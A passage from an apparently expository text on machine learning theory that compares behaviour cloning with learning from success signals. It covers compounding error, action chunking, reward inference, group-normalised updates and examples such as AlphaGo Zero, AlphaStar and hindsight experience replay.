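A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list, so it can match the expert's choice exactly. A robot arm moves by distances and angles, which can take any value in a range. If the expert moves 3.217 millimetres and the copy moves 3.218, the results above count this as a mistake, and the copy will make one at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy can be very close to the expert and still never match. For such actions, the size of the errors matters, and so does whether small errors grow.

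They can grow exponentially. A simplified version of one of their examples shows how. Let x be how far the card is out of line, and suppose that at each step:

next x = ±1.1·x + u

Here u is the arm's correction, and the sign is a fixed property of the machine that the learner doesn't know. The expert knows it and keeps x at exactly zero, so the demonstrations never reveal it. The copy starts with a tiny error. Near zero, any smooth policy makes a correction roughly proportional to the error, u = k·x, so each step multiplies the error by either 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k, depending on the machine. The error can shrink in the first case only if k is negative and in the second only if k is positive, so whatever k the learner chooses, the error grows on at least one of the two machines. With the safest choice, k = 0, an error of 0.01 millimetres becomes about 1.2 millimetres after 50 steps.

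That machine is unstable, since errors grow if the arm does nothing. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns stable systems, in which disturbances die out by themselves. They constructed a family of stable systems in which any smooth policy that is deterministic, or that adds the same noise in every state, can have an error in use of about 1.05^H times its training error, up to a limit, where H is the number of steps. For 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. In unstable systems, the factor can be 2^H for any kind of policy. When they trained policies on their stable example, the error in use rose as the error on held-out demonstrations fell, and random actions did better than any trained policy.

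These bounds also apply to algorithms that know the reward, if they learn only from the expert's recordings. So adding success labels to the recordings wouldn't be enough. The learner has to find out how the machine responds to actions that the expert didn't take, either from its own attempts or from more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert's control damps disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted road images added this kind of variety.

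Robot trainers also use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, analysed systems in which a deviation in the state or action can carry over in full to the next state. If the policy looks at every step, a deviation of 1 millimetre can persist and also shift the next action by 1 millimetre, for a total of 2 millimetres. The deviation can double in this way at each step, growing by a factor of 2^H over H steps. If the policy takes k actions from one observation, the original deviation shifts each action by the same amount, so the total deviation grows by a factor of only k + 1 over those k steps. Over 20 steps, the factors are about a million without chunking, 1,296 with k =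 5 and 121 with k = 10. The calculation assumes that the policy can predict the later actions in a chunk as accurately as the first.

Lazzati and colleagues showed that a policy can achieve the same bound without observing less often, if it chooses a new action at every step based on an observation from k steps earlier. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, one-step policies succeeded in 68.9 per cent of attempts, chunked policies in 89.2 per cent and delayed policies in 94.0 per cent. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunking did much better than delay. Part of the benefit was unrelated to growing errors. People opening a drawer paused for several steps at the handle, and a policy that uses only the current observation has no way to determine how long it has already waited.

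Another option is to divide the range of movements into bins and have the policy choose a bin, which allows log loss to be used. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the rounding error grows only polynomially with H. The result requires stable dynamics and a policy whose probabilities for the bins change gradually from one state to the next.

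### The expert as a ceiling

All these bounds measure how far the copy falls short of the expert, who, as Foster and colleagues state, need not be optimal. If an operator seats the card in 80 per cent of attempts, a policy trained on unlimited demonstrations from that operator, with no copying errors, also seats it in 80 per cent. The training objective does not take success into account, so it penalises a departure from the expert equally whether it would have ruined the attempt or rescued it.

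Suppose an operator uses two methods equally often, one that works 95 per cent of the time and one that works 60 per cent. The operator and a perfect copy both succeed in 77.5 per cent of attempts. If the trainer discards the failed demonstrations, the better method makes up 61 per cent of what remains, and a copy of that mixture succeeds about 81 per cent of the time. But discarding failures requires a success signal, and an agent that trains on that signal directly can abandon the worse method and reach 95 per cent.

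Training a copy to match an expert normally limits it to the expert's success rate, but a copy can sometimes do better. If an operator makes random slips in 2 per cent of steps and any slip ruins the attempt, the operator completes a 20-step task 67 per cent of the time. A copy that always takes the operator's most common action in each state leaves out the slips and could succeed every time. It would still repeat a bad habit, because the habit is the operator's most common action. The limit matters little when the expert is very good, or when an agent learning by trial and error would never succeed.

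A stronger reply is that the trainer wants more than success. Rajaraman and colleagues and Foster and colleagues both justify learning from demonstrations by noting that it is often hard to write a reward for the behaviour people want. A success signal provides at most one bit per attempt, while a demonstration with 100 steps records 100 choices. If the operator never scrapes the circuit board, a policy that copies the operator well will seldom scrape it either, even if nobody mentioned scraping. Under a success signal, such habits depend on the starting policy and on which of the many successful policies training happens to reach.

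Behaviour cloning copies an operator's habits as closely as their precautions. A recording also contains no examples of forbidden actions. If the recorded force never exceeded 20 newtons, there may have been a limit, or the task may never have needed more. In a state where pressing harder would help, the copy cannot determine which explanation is right. A learner that knew the operator's goal could work it out.

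### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the expert's goal, but many rewards explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, Ng and Russell's example, fits any behaviour. A reward of 1 for each action that matches the expert's, and 0 otherwise, makes the expert optimal but adds no information beyond the demonstrations. We can't tell from behaviour whether a reward includes potential-based shaping, but this is harmless because the best policies are the same either way.

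Demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that match in the recorded setting but differ elsewhere. Suppose an operator always approaches from the left because a cable hangs on the right. A reward that penalises touching the cable and one that penalises approaching from the right both fit every demonstration. But if someone moves the cable to the left, an agent with the second reward will run into it. Demonstrations with the cable in different places would distinguish the two rewards.

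Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) describes a further ambiguity that more demonstrations can't remove. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert acts optimally, but real people make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. An operator who usually seats the card may want it seated and be good at the job. But the operator could also want the card left out and always pick the worst action for that purpose, or want nothing and simply move that way. These explanations predict the same action in every state, so we can't tell them apart by observing behaviour.

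Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work, because absurd explanations like these are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of human preferences and errors is probably more complex. The learner therefore has to start with assumptions about which actions are mistakes. For example, a robot should probably copy the pause at the drawer handle if people were checking their grip, as Lazzati and colleagues suggest they may have been, but it shouldn't if they were only slow to react.

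Most methods assume that the expert is noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. A success label from the operator could also help by showing whether they want the card seated. But the learner would have to assume that the operator labels attempts honestly and competently, which is another assumption about how behaviour relates to goals.

### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

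With the noisy-rationality assumption in place, ordinary copying already amounts to inferring a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved this for supervised fine-tuning of language models. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and they assume that the expert chooses tokens with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value. Under these assumptions, and without discounting or any extra penalty on the reward, fine-tuning maximises the same objective as a known method of inverse reinforcement learning. The two are linked by the equation:

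log-probability of a token = r + V(text with the token) − V(text before it)

Here r is the inferred reward for the token, and V is the value still to come from a point in the text. The difference between the two V terms is potential-based shaping with no discounting. The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities therefore serve as a reward for each token, correct up to shaping.

Li and colleagues used this reward to train the models further. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their sum favours short answers. To correct for this, they subtracted the log-probabilities of a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked answer about overtime pay, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. With GPT-4o as the judge, the further-trained versions of four models beat the plain fine-tuned versions in 57 to 67 per cent of comparisons on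 one set of instructions. Without the subtraction, the further-trained versions won about half or fewer.

However, the inferred reward contains no new evidence about success. If an agent maximises the log-probabilities plus the usual bonus for randomness, the best policy is the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities instead rewards the agent for going further in the direction that fine-tuning had already taken. That improved the answers here, but if the demonstrators had regularly made the same arithmetic mistake, the reward would have favoured it too.

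## How many attempts a success signal needs

An agent that learns from a success signal has to make its own attempts, and the number it needs depends mostly on how often it already succeeds.

### A combination lock

Theorists often study this problem with a combination lock. Suppose an attempt has ten steps with four possible actions at each. Only one sequence opens the lock, and every other sequence gets a 0, even one with nine right actions. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, that takes about four months of continuous trying.

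Feedback about partial progress shortens the search enormously:

| What the agent gets | Attempts to open the lock |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail at the end | about 1,048,576 on average, acting at random |
| Number of right actions, at the end | 22 at most |
| A click after each right action | 4 at most |
| One demonstration | 1 |

The click is a simple shaped reward. The agent can try the first action at all ten steps, then the second, then the third. After those three attempts it knows the whole sequence, and its fourth attempt opens the lock. The number of right actions is a graded reward. After a first attempt, the agent can change one action at a time and see how the number changes. It needs at most two changes per step to find the right action, and then one more attempt to open the lock.

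An agent can benefit from a demonstration without copying it perfectly. In a ten-step task, an agent that picks the right action half the time at each step succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. At 70 per cent it succeeds about once in 35, and at 90 per cent about once in three. Because small gains at each step multiply, even mediocre demonstrations can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

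The figure of a million assumes that the agent learns only from the success signal. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a much harder lock with 100 steps and ten actions, which random actions would open once in 10^100 attempts. Its algorithm, HOMER, learned to open it. Each step has only a few underlying states, and HOMER can learn to recognise them and reach each one deliberately before it has received any reward. Extra rewards can make the task harder if they mislead the agent. In one version of the lock in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022), an extra reward of 0.1, given half the time, draws the agent away from the right path.

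Trainers can also start attempts partway through. An agent that starts after nine correct actions needs at most four attempts to find the tenth, and it can then work backwards one step at a time. This only works if the trainer can put the agent in those states and the agent can tell them apart. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a lock in which the agent's observations hide whether it is in a good or a bad state. Restarts don't make this lock easy, because learning to decode the observations would take an amount of data exponential in the number of steps.

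### Copying one's own successes

Neural networks learn by following *gradients*. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each parameter of the network changes, and a training step moves the parameters a little in that direction. Let P(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces the attempt τ. The success rate p is the sum of P(τ) over all successful attempts. Since calculus gives ∇P = P · ∇log P, we get:

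∇p = sum over successful attempts of P(τ) · ∇log P(τ)

∇p = p · (average of ∇log P(τ) over successful attempts)

The second line follows from the first because τ makes up a share P(τ)/p of the successes. Davis and Recht (2025) give this derivation for language models in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states an equivalent result as a theorem.

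The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms for how the environment responds, which don't depend on the policy. So the average in the second line is the gradient that behaviour cloning would follow if the agent's own successes were the demonstrations, and learning from a success signal follows this gradient at a speed proportional to the success rate.

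Only one sequence opens the lock, so a demonstration of it and the success signal change the policy in the same direction. They differ only in how often they do so. A trainer can use the demonstration at every training step, while an untrained agent relying on the success signal succeeds about once in a million attempts and learns nothing from the rest.

Dividing the identity by p gives the gradient of log p, which no longer shrinks when successes are rare. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* puts this into practice with a small change. After N attempts at a problem with K successes, the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, adds up the gradients of the successes and divides by N. The new method divides by K. On average, this multiplies ∇p by:

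(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 per cent, the multiplier is 7.7. Dividing by p would give 100, but the multiplier can never exceed N, because a batch without any success produces no update. Davis and Recht likewise say of this family of algorithms that no weighting will help if neither the model nor the trainer can produce a right answer.

On a single problem, the policy with the highest p also has the highest log p. But when one network trains on many problems, log p puts more weight on those the network seldom solves. The new method did better than the standard ones on every model and task in the 2026 experiments. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting to another, and expect the best choice to vary by case.

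Instead of taking a small step, a trainer can collect the successes and train a new policy to copy them completely. This is success conditioning, and Russo proved how much it improves a policy. At every state, three quantities are equal:

- the relative gain in the chance of success from choosing the next action by the new policy and then continuing with the old one
- the size of the change in the policy, measured as the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the old policy's actions
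- the *action-influence*, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the chance of success across the old policy's actions

The arm that scrapes the circuit board in half of its attempts succeeded in 10 per cent of its careful attempts and 50 per cent of its rough ones. The mean success rate is 30 per cent and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the action-influence is (20/30)² = 0.44. Success conditioning should therefore raise the success rate by 44 per cent of its old value, and it does, to 43.3 per cent.

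Action-influence can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If an agent starts by choosing each option half the time, one round of conditioning makes it choose the better one 50.5 per cent of the time, which closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy. The trainer would have to repeat the procedure about 230 times before the agent chose the better option in 99 per cent of attempts. The trainer can detect this problem without making new attempts by measuring how far the policy moved on the successful ones, because a small movement means a small gain.

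The guarantee applies to a perfect copy of the conditioned policy, which a finite number of successes only approximates. Luck also limits the gain. If some slots happen to be loose and accept a card at a bad angle, the recorded successes will include some bad angles. The new policy may copy those angles, which can then fail on a tighter slot.

### Comparing attempts in groups

The basic algorithm learns nothing from failures, since their reward is zero. Group-normalised methods such as GRPO use the failures for comparison, by giving each attempt at a problem an *advantage* relative to its group:

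advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures slightly less probable.

With a large group, the mean is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Successes then have an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and occur with probability p. Failures have an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)) and occur with probability 1 − p. Adding up the two contributions gives the average update:

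√(p(1 − p)) · (average ∇log P over successes − average ∇log P over failures)

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives this formula and uses it to explain why problems of middling difficulty are the most useful. Without the division by the standard deviation, the first factor would be p(1 − p). At a success rate of 1 per cent, the division raises this factor from about 0.01 to about 0.1. The difference in brackets also varies from problem to problem, so the first factor alone doesn't determine the size of the update.

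A more severe limit comes from small groups. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | √(p(1 − p)) | Useful groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 57% |
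| 50% | 0.50 | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, twelve out of thirteen groups of eight attempts are wasted, and the trainer would need groups of 69 attempts for half of them to be useful. On the untrained lock, only about one group of eight in 131,000 would contain a success. The table is symmetrical because the method also learns little from problems that the agent nearly always solves.

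Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small second network to predict which problems would produce a mix of successes and failures, and used it to choose the training problems. On a large set of mathematics problems, five language models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO with 28 to 64 per cent fewer updates. This method works only if some of the available problems are of suitable difficulty. A trainer with a single hard task, such as the memory card, has to make the task easier or improve the starting policy.

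### One label for many steps

A successful attempt usually contains some poor actions, and a success signal reinforces them along with the good ones. Over many attempts the errors average out, since good actions appear more often in successes than in failures. Theorists have asked how many more attempts learning this way takes than learning from a reward for each step.

The lock suggests that the answer depends on what the final label measures. A click at each step reduced the search to 4 attempts, and a count of right actions at the end reduced it to 22. Both are tiny compared with a million. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a general result of this kind for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each recording comes with the total of its step rewards but not the step rewards themselves. The learner looks for a reward function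 whose totals match the recorded ones, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs any algorithm that needs them. For any given policy, the error in its estimated return is at most of order:

H^1.5 · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N is the number of recordings, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a given action in a given state and how often the recorded attempts do.

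Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose the lock's state is the number of steps taken so far. Random attempts take the right action at any given step a quarter of the time, so C is only 4. A cruder analysis would have used 1,048,576, because the complete right sequence turns up only once in that many random attempts.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined, up to logarithmic factors, how many more recordings are needed when they include only the total reward instead of the reward for each step. For a task with H steps, each worth up to 1, learning a policy within ε of the best return takes at least on the order of H³/ε² recordings with step rewards and H⁴/ε² with only the total. Having only the total therefore multiplies the number of recordings by H, which is a factor of 100 for a task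 with 100 steps.

But they also proved a far worse result for tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Their example is a lock with two actions per step. Random recordings contain each right action half the time, so C is at most 2. Even so, for any way of learning from n recordings there is a lock on which the learned policy's expected success rate falls short of the best by at least:

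¼ · (1 − n / 2^(H − 1))

With 20 steps and 262,144 recordings, that is still one eighth. Almost every recording has the label 0, whether it contains one mistake or ten. A sum changes whenever one step changes, so the learner can detect each step's effect separately, while a product of zeros and ones changes only when all the other steps are right.

A single bit per attempt can still work if the chance of a 1 rises gradually with the quality of the attempt. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assumed a logistic model:

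chance of a 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ))

Here φ is a list of known features of the attempt and w is a list of their unknown weights. On the lock, the features could record which action the agent took at each step, and each right action would multiply the odds of passing by some factor. Attempts with five right actions would pass more often than those with four, and the agent could estimate the weights from the difference. Chatterji and colleagues gave an algorithm whose total shortfall over N attempts grows as √N, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. The bound on the total shortfall is polynomial in the numbers of steps, states and actions.

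It also contains a factor κ, which is large when the label is nearly certain. If the worst attempts pass with probability q, κ is at least 1/(q(1 − q)). This minimum is about 11 when the worst attempts pass one time in ten, and about a million when they pass one time in a million. The number of attempts needed to reach a given average shortfall grows in proportion to κ. The method therefore works well with a lenient judge who sometimes passes a half-decent attempt, but not with a lock that opens only for one sequence.

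These results mostly take the data as given, or assume a small number of states. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data in environments of any size. It uses a measure called *coverability*, which is the worst coverage ratio that remains when a single dataset is chosen to cover every policy the agent might consider as well as possible. If coverability is C, an agent that sees only total rewards needs of order C·H³/ε² attempts, times a factor for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. That is within a factor of about H of a standard guarantee for step rewards. The agent must revise its estimates of step rewards and future return together, because if it settles the rewards first, it can get stuck where further attempts provide no new information.

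When coverability is poor, the gap can be exponential. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step task with fully known dynamics and a reward described by d numbers. An agent that sees the reward at each step can learn the task in about d²/ε² attempts. An agent that sees only the total needs exponentially many attempts in d, because the task becomes as hard as a known search problem in which nearly all choices earn the same reward. Step rewards let the agent use the reward function's simple form to make up for poor coverage, but adding the rewards together can destroy that form.

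Some of these theorems are more encouraging than others largely because their assumptions differ. Learning from a single label per attempt requires few extra attempts when the label is a sum of contributions from each step and the data cover each step well. The label can be nearly useless when it depends on all the steps at once, as a strict success check often does. Most real tasks fall in between, because mistakes can often be corrected, as when a robot arm realigns a card it has misaligned.

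Trainers sometimes turn success signals into step rewards by stopping an attempt partway, running the policy from that point many times, and counting the successes. Jia and colleagues proved that how much an action changes the chance of success, compared with the policy's usual choice, is a valid step reward, whichever policy the trainer uses for the test runs. Using the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy. In a predictable environment, the changes cancel over an attempt, as in potential-based shaping, but the chances add up and can reward an agent for staying in promising states. Either kind of step reward only helps a policy that sometimes succeeds. After one right action on the ten-step lock, a random policy still needs 262,144 attempts on average to finish the sequence.

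### Losing coverage during training

A policy that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by how many attempts the policy needs, on average, to produce a best-scoring answer. They construct a problem on which the starting policy needs at most six. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE can take a number of steps that grows exponentially as the allowed shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks. The average reward rises throughout, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare before it recovers. Drawing a few answers from the starting policy and keeping the best would have solved the problem.

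A small calculation shows how the decline can begin. Suppose a model gives a perfect answer (reward 1) one time in six, a good answer (reward 0.9) four times in six, and a worthless answer (reward 0) one time in six, for an average reward of 0.77. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has an adjustable score, and an update changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The perfect answer's score rises by 0.039 units and the good answer's by 0.089, because the model produces the good answer four times as often. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the good answer's larger gain slightly lowers the perfect answer's probability, even though the perfect answer has the highest reward.

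A success signal avoids this trap if only the perfect answer passes. On a single problem, the average reward is then the probability of a perfect answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. The graded reward caused the trouble by rewarding a common, nearly right answer. This favors strict success checks, but only where the agent already passes them often enough to learn. When one network is trained on many problems, training could still raise the average success rate while lowering the success rate on some of them.

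Penalising the policy for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent the collapse in Huang and colleagues' example. A penalty weak enough to let the policy become nearly perfect is also too weak to protect the best answer on the way. Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but to reset its reference point to the latest policy at regular intervals, so that each round makes a modest, safe improvement. If the agent solved every round exactly, its shortfall after t rounds would be at most:

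log(C) / (η·t)

Here C is the starting coverage measure and η sets how far the policy can move in each round. Because of the logarithm, poor coverage adds few rounds, but it still adds many attempts. The paper's bound on total attempts is proportional to C for a simplified version of a common algorithm, under further assumptions about the network. On the lock, C is 1,048,576. Since C averages over problems, a few very hard ones can dominate it. If a model solves 99 problems half the time and one problem once in a million attempts, C is about 10,000.

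### Learning a chain of steps from its final answer

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes out many intermediate steps, and trainers often check only the final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, asked when this produces correct steps. In their simplified model, the agent already has a fixed set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill and step they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

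ratio = (chance of passing if the agent uses this skill here) / (chance of passing if it uses another)

On average, training makes a skill more probable at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. If the right skill's ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin at every step, and every wrong skill's ratio stays below 1, the number of updates the agent needs to learn the whole chain grows with the square of the chain's length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a related result, that group-normalised updates make correct reasoning more probable if it leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does.

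The quadratic figure counts updates, not attempts. Barzilai and colleagues assume the agent keeps trying until it succeeds for each update. The lock easily meets their condition, because one wrong action makes success impossible, so the ratio is infinite. But the first success still takes about a million attempts.

Chains that tolerate mistakes are much easier to start on. Suppose that a wrong step leaves a probability λ of still reaching the right answer, and that a beginner uses the right skill a quarter of the time at each of ten steps:

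| Chance of recovering from each wrong step (λ) | Beginner's success rate | Ratio for the right skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the lock) | about 1 in a million | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 in 110 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 46% | 1.11 |

Forgiving tasks thus give the agent more successes to learn from, but each success is weaker evidence that a particular step was right.

Frequent success can also give almost no evidence about which choices are right. In a parity problem, the agent sees a string of bits, each 1 or −1, and must multiply together the bits whose positions are on a hidden list. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. Barzilai and colleagues show that, for an agent that starts by choosing at random, the ratio for the right choice exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d − 1), where d is the number of bits. With 20 bits, that is about two parts in a million. The agent succeeds in about half of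 its attempts from the beginning, yet learning which bits matter can take exponentially long. Barzilai and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer.

The paper's last example concerns the starting policy. To put it in terms of the robot arm, suppose that inserting a card takes two steps and that the arm can use method A or method B at each. Using A twice works for every card, using B twice works for half of the cards, and mixing the methods never works. The arm can't choose its method by looking at the card. Its starting policy uses A with probability p at each step.

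If the arm uses A at the first step, it succeeds when it also uses A at the second, which has probability p. If it uses B first, it needs B again and a suitable card, which has probability (1 − p)/2. A is the better first choice only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, that is, above one third. Above that point, training leads the arm to use A every time, with a success rate of 100 per cent. Below it, training leads the arm to use B every time, and its success rate stays at 50 per cent.

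The starting success rate is almost no help in predicting the rate after training. An arm that uses method A 30 per cent of the time starts by succeeding in 33.5 per cent of attempts, and one that uses it 40 per cent of the time succeeds in 34 per cent. A few demonstrations of method A could raise an arm's use of it from 30 to 40 per cent, which would hardly change its starting success rate but would double its success rate at the end of training.

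## Comparisons in games and simulators

In a game or a simulator, a trainer can keep the task fixed, change the teaching signal and run millions of attempts. The success check is usually exact, because the program tracks the score or the position of every object. But few experiments change only the signal, so most results also depend on what other help each agent had.

### Learning Go from wins and losses

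*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares two ways of training the same kind of neural network to play the board game Go. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts in recorded games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and played against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero*.

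The two players had the same architecture, but the copy learned from a fixed collection of human games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of its own in those three days. AlphaGo Zero also learned from more than the final results. In each position, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, to find moves that led to good positions. The search usually favoured stronger moves than the network did alone. Training adjusted the network to predict both the search's choice of move and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

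AlphaGo Zero learned largely by copying a slower, more careful version of itself, which combined its network with search and improved as the network did. In a larger version trained for 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so the program can score finished games without false passes and work out the consequences of any move. Self-play also keeps the success rate near one half at every stage. A beginner playing a champion would almost never get a reward, but when two beginners play each other, one of them wins. Self-play therefore avoids the long wait for a first success on the combination lock. Search also produces many training examples from each result. From 4.9 million results, the network trained on about 1.4 billion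 positions, counting repeats, each with its own improved choice of moves.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, tested the effect of an opponent separately. They trained simulated racing drones with one of two rewards, either alone or against another learning drone. The shaped reward paid for progress towards the next gate. The simpler one paid for passing gates and completing laps, with more for doing so in the lead, and subtracted penalties for crashes and sharp turns. (It was therefore sparser than the shaped reward, but not a bare success signal.)

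On tracks without obstacles, a drone that trained alone on the simpler reward took 11 to 13 per cent longer per lap than one that trained alone on the shaped reward. The best racer of the four trained on the simpler reward with an opponent. It won 91 per cent of its simulated races on average. Its wins included all 50 races against the drone that trained alone on the shaped reward on one open track, and 42 of 50 on the other. Adding an opponent and a reward for overtaking didn't help the drone trained on the shaped reward.

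The shaped reward caused a problem on tracks with obstacles, where the drone had to fly away from a gate before it could reach it. A lone drone with the shaped reward completed none of its runs on either obstacle track. With the simpler reward, a lone drone completed 98 per cent of its runs on the easier track but none on the harder one. As in potential-based shaping, the drone regains the reward it loses on a detour, ignoring discounting, but the loss comes first and training never got past it.

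### Why StarCraft still needed human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also had a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues nevertheless called their use of human data "critical" in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A player sees only part of the map and has about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions. AlphaStar didn't use the kind of search that helped AlphaGo Zero because it lacked an accurate model of what would happen next.

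AlphaStar's network first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded human games. This alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. The main training, in which many agents played each other, started only with agents that had learned from human games (DeepMind, 2019). A penalty then kept each agent close to its human-trained starting policy, and some agents earned extra reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players.

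In a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the copy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

For comparison, the game's "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418. These runs were much shorter than the main one, so an agent without human data might have improved with more training.

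Self-play provides wins in StarCraft too, so a shortage of wins can't be the whole explanation. Vinyals and colleagues point to the difficulty of discovering new strategies. An agent that fights well on the ground will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because using them well takes a long and precise sequence of actions. It then learns from the success signal to avoid aircraft, and an opponent with the same habits won't punish it for doing so. Human games gave the agents many strategies that already worked. In the table, reinforcement learning added 84 points to the copy's rating without the penalty and 464 with it, which suggests that keeping those strategies available during training mattered more than starting with them.

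### Turning a failure into a success at another goal

A robot arm learning to put a box in a particular place has no equally skilled opponent to keep its success rate near one half. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found another way to produce early successes. Their policy receives the goal as an additional input. If the arm tries to push a box to point A and the box stops at point B, the attempt fails, but the same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been B.

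The computer therefore stores the attempt twice. In the copy with goal A, the reward is −1 at every step. In the copy with goal B, it's −1 until the box reaches B and 0 from then on. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from old attempts regardless of what the agent was aiming for. At first, the substitute goals are places a box can reach through more or less random pushing, and they get harder as the agent improves.

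In a toy task, an agent had to turn one pattern of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved it for up to 13 bits (8,192 patterns), and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it for up to 50 bits (about 10^15 patterns). Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The agent learned none of these three tasks without relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it.

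Half of the training attempts at the lifting task, however, began from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, which amounts to a very small demonstration. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table. Relabelling can only teach an agent to reach outcomes it sometimes produces. If an arm keeps dropping a memory card beside its slot, relabelled attempts will teach it to put cards beside the slot, which may help it steer the card but not press it in.

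They then replaced the success signal with a shaped reward based on distance:

r = λ·(old distance)^p − (new distance)^p

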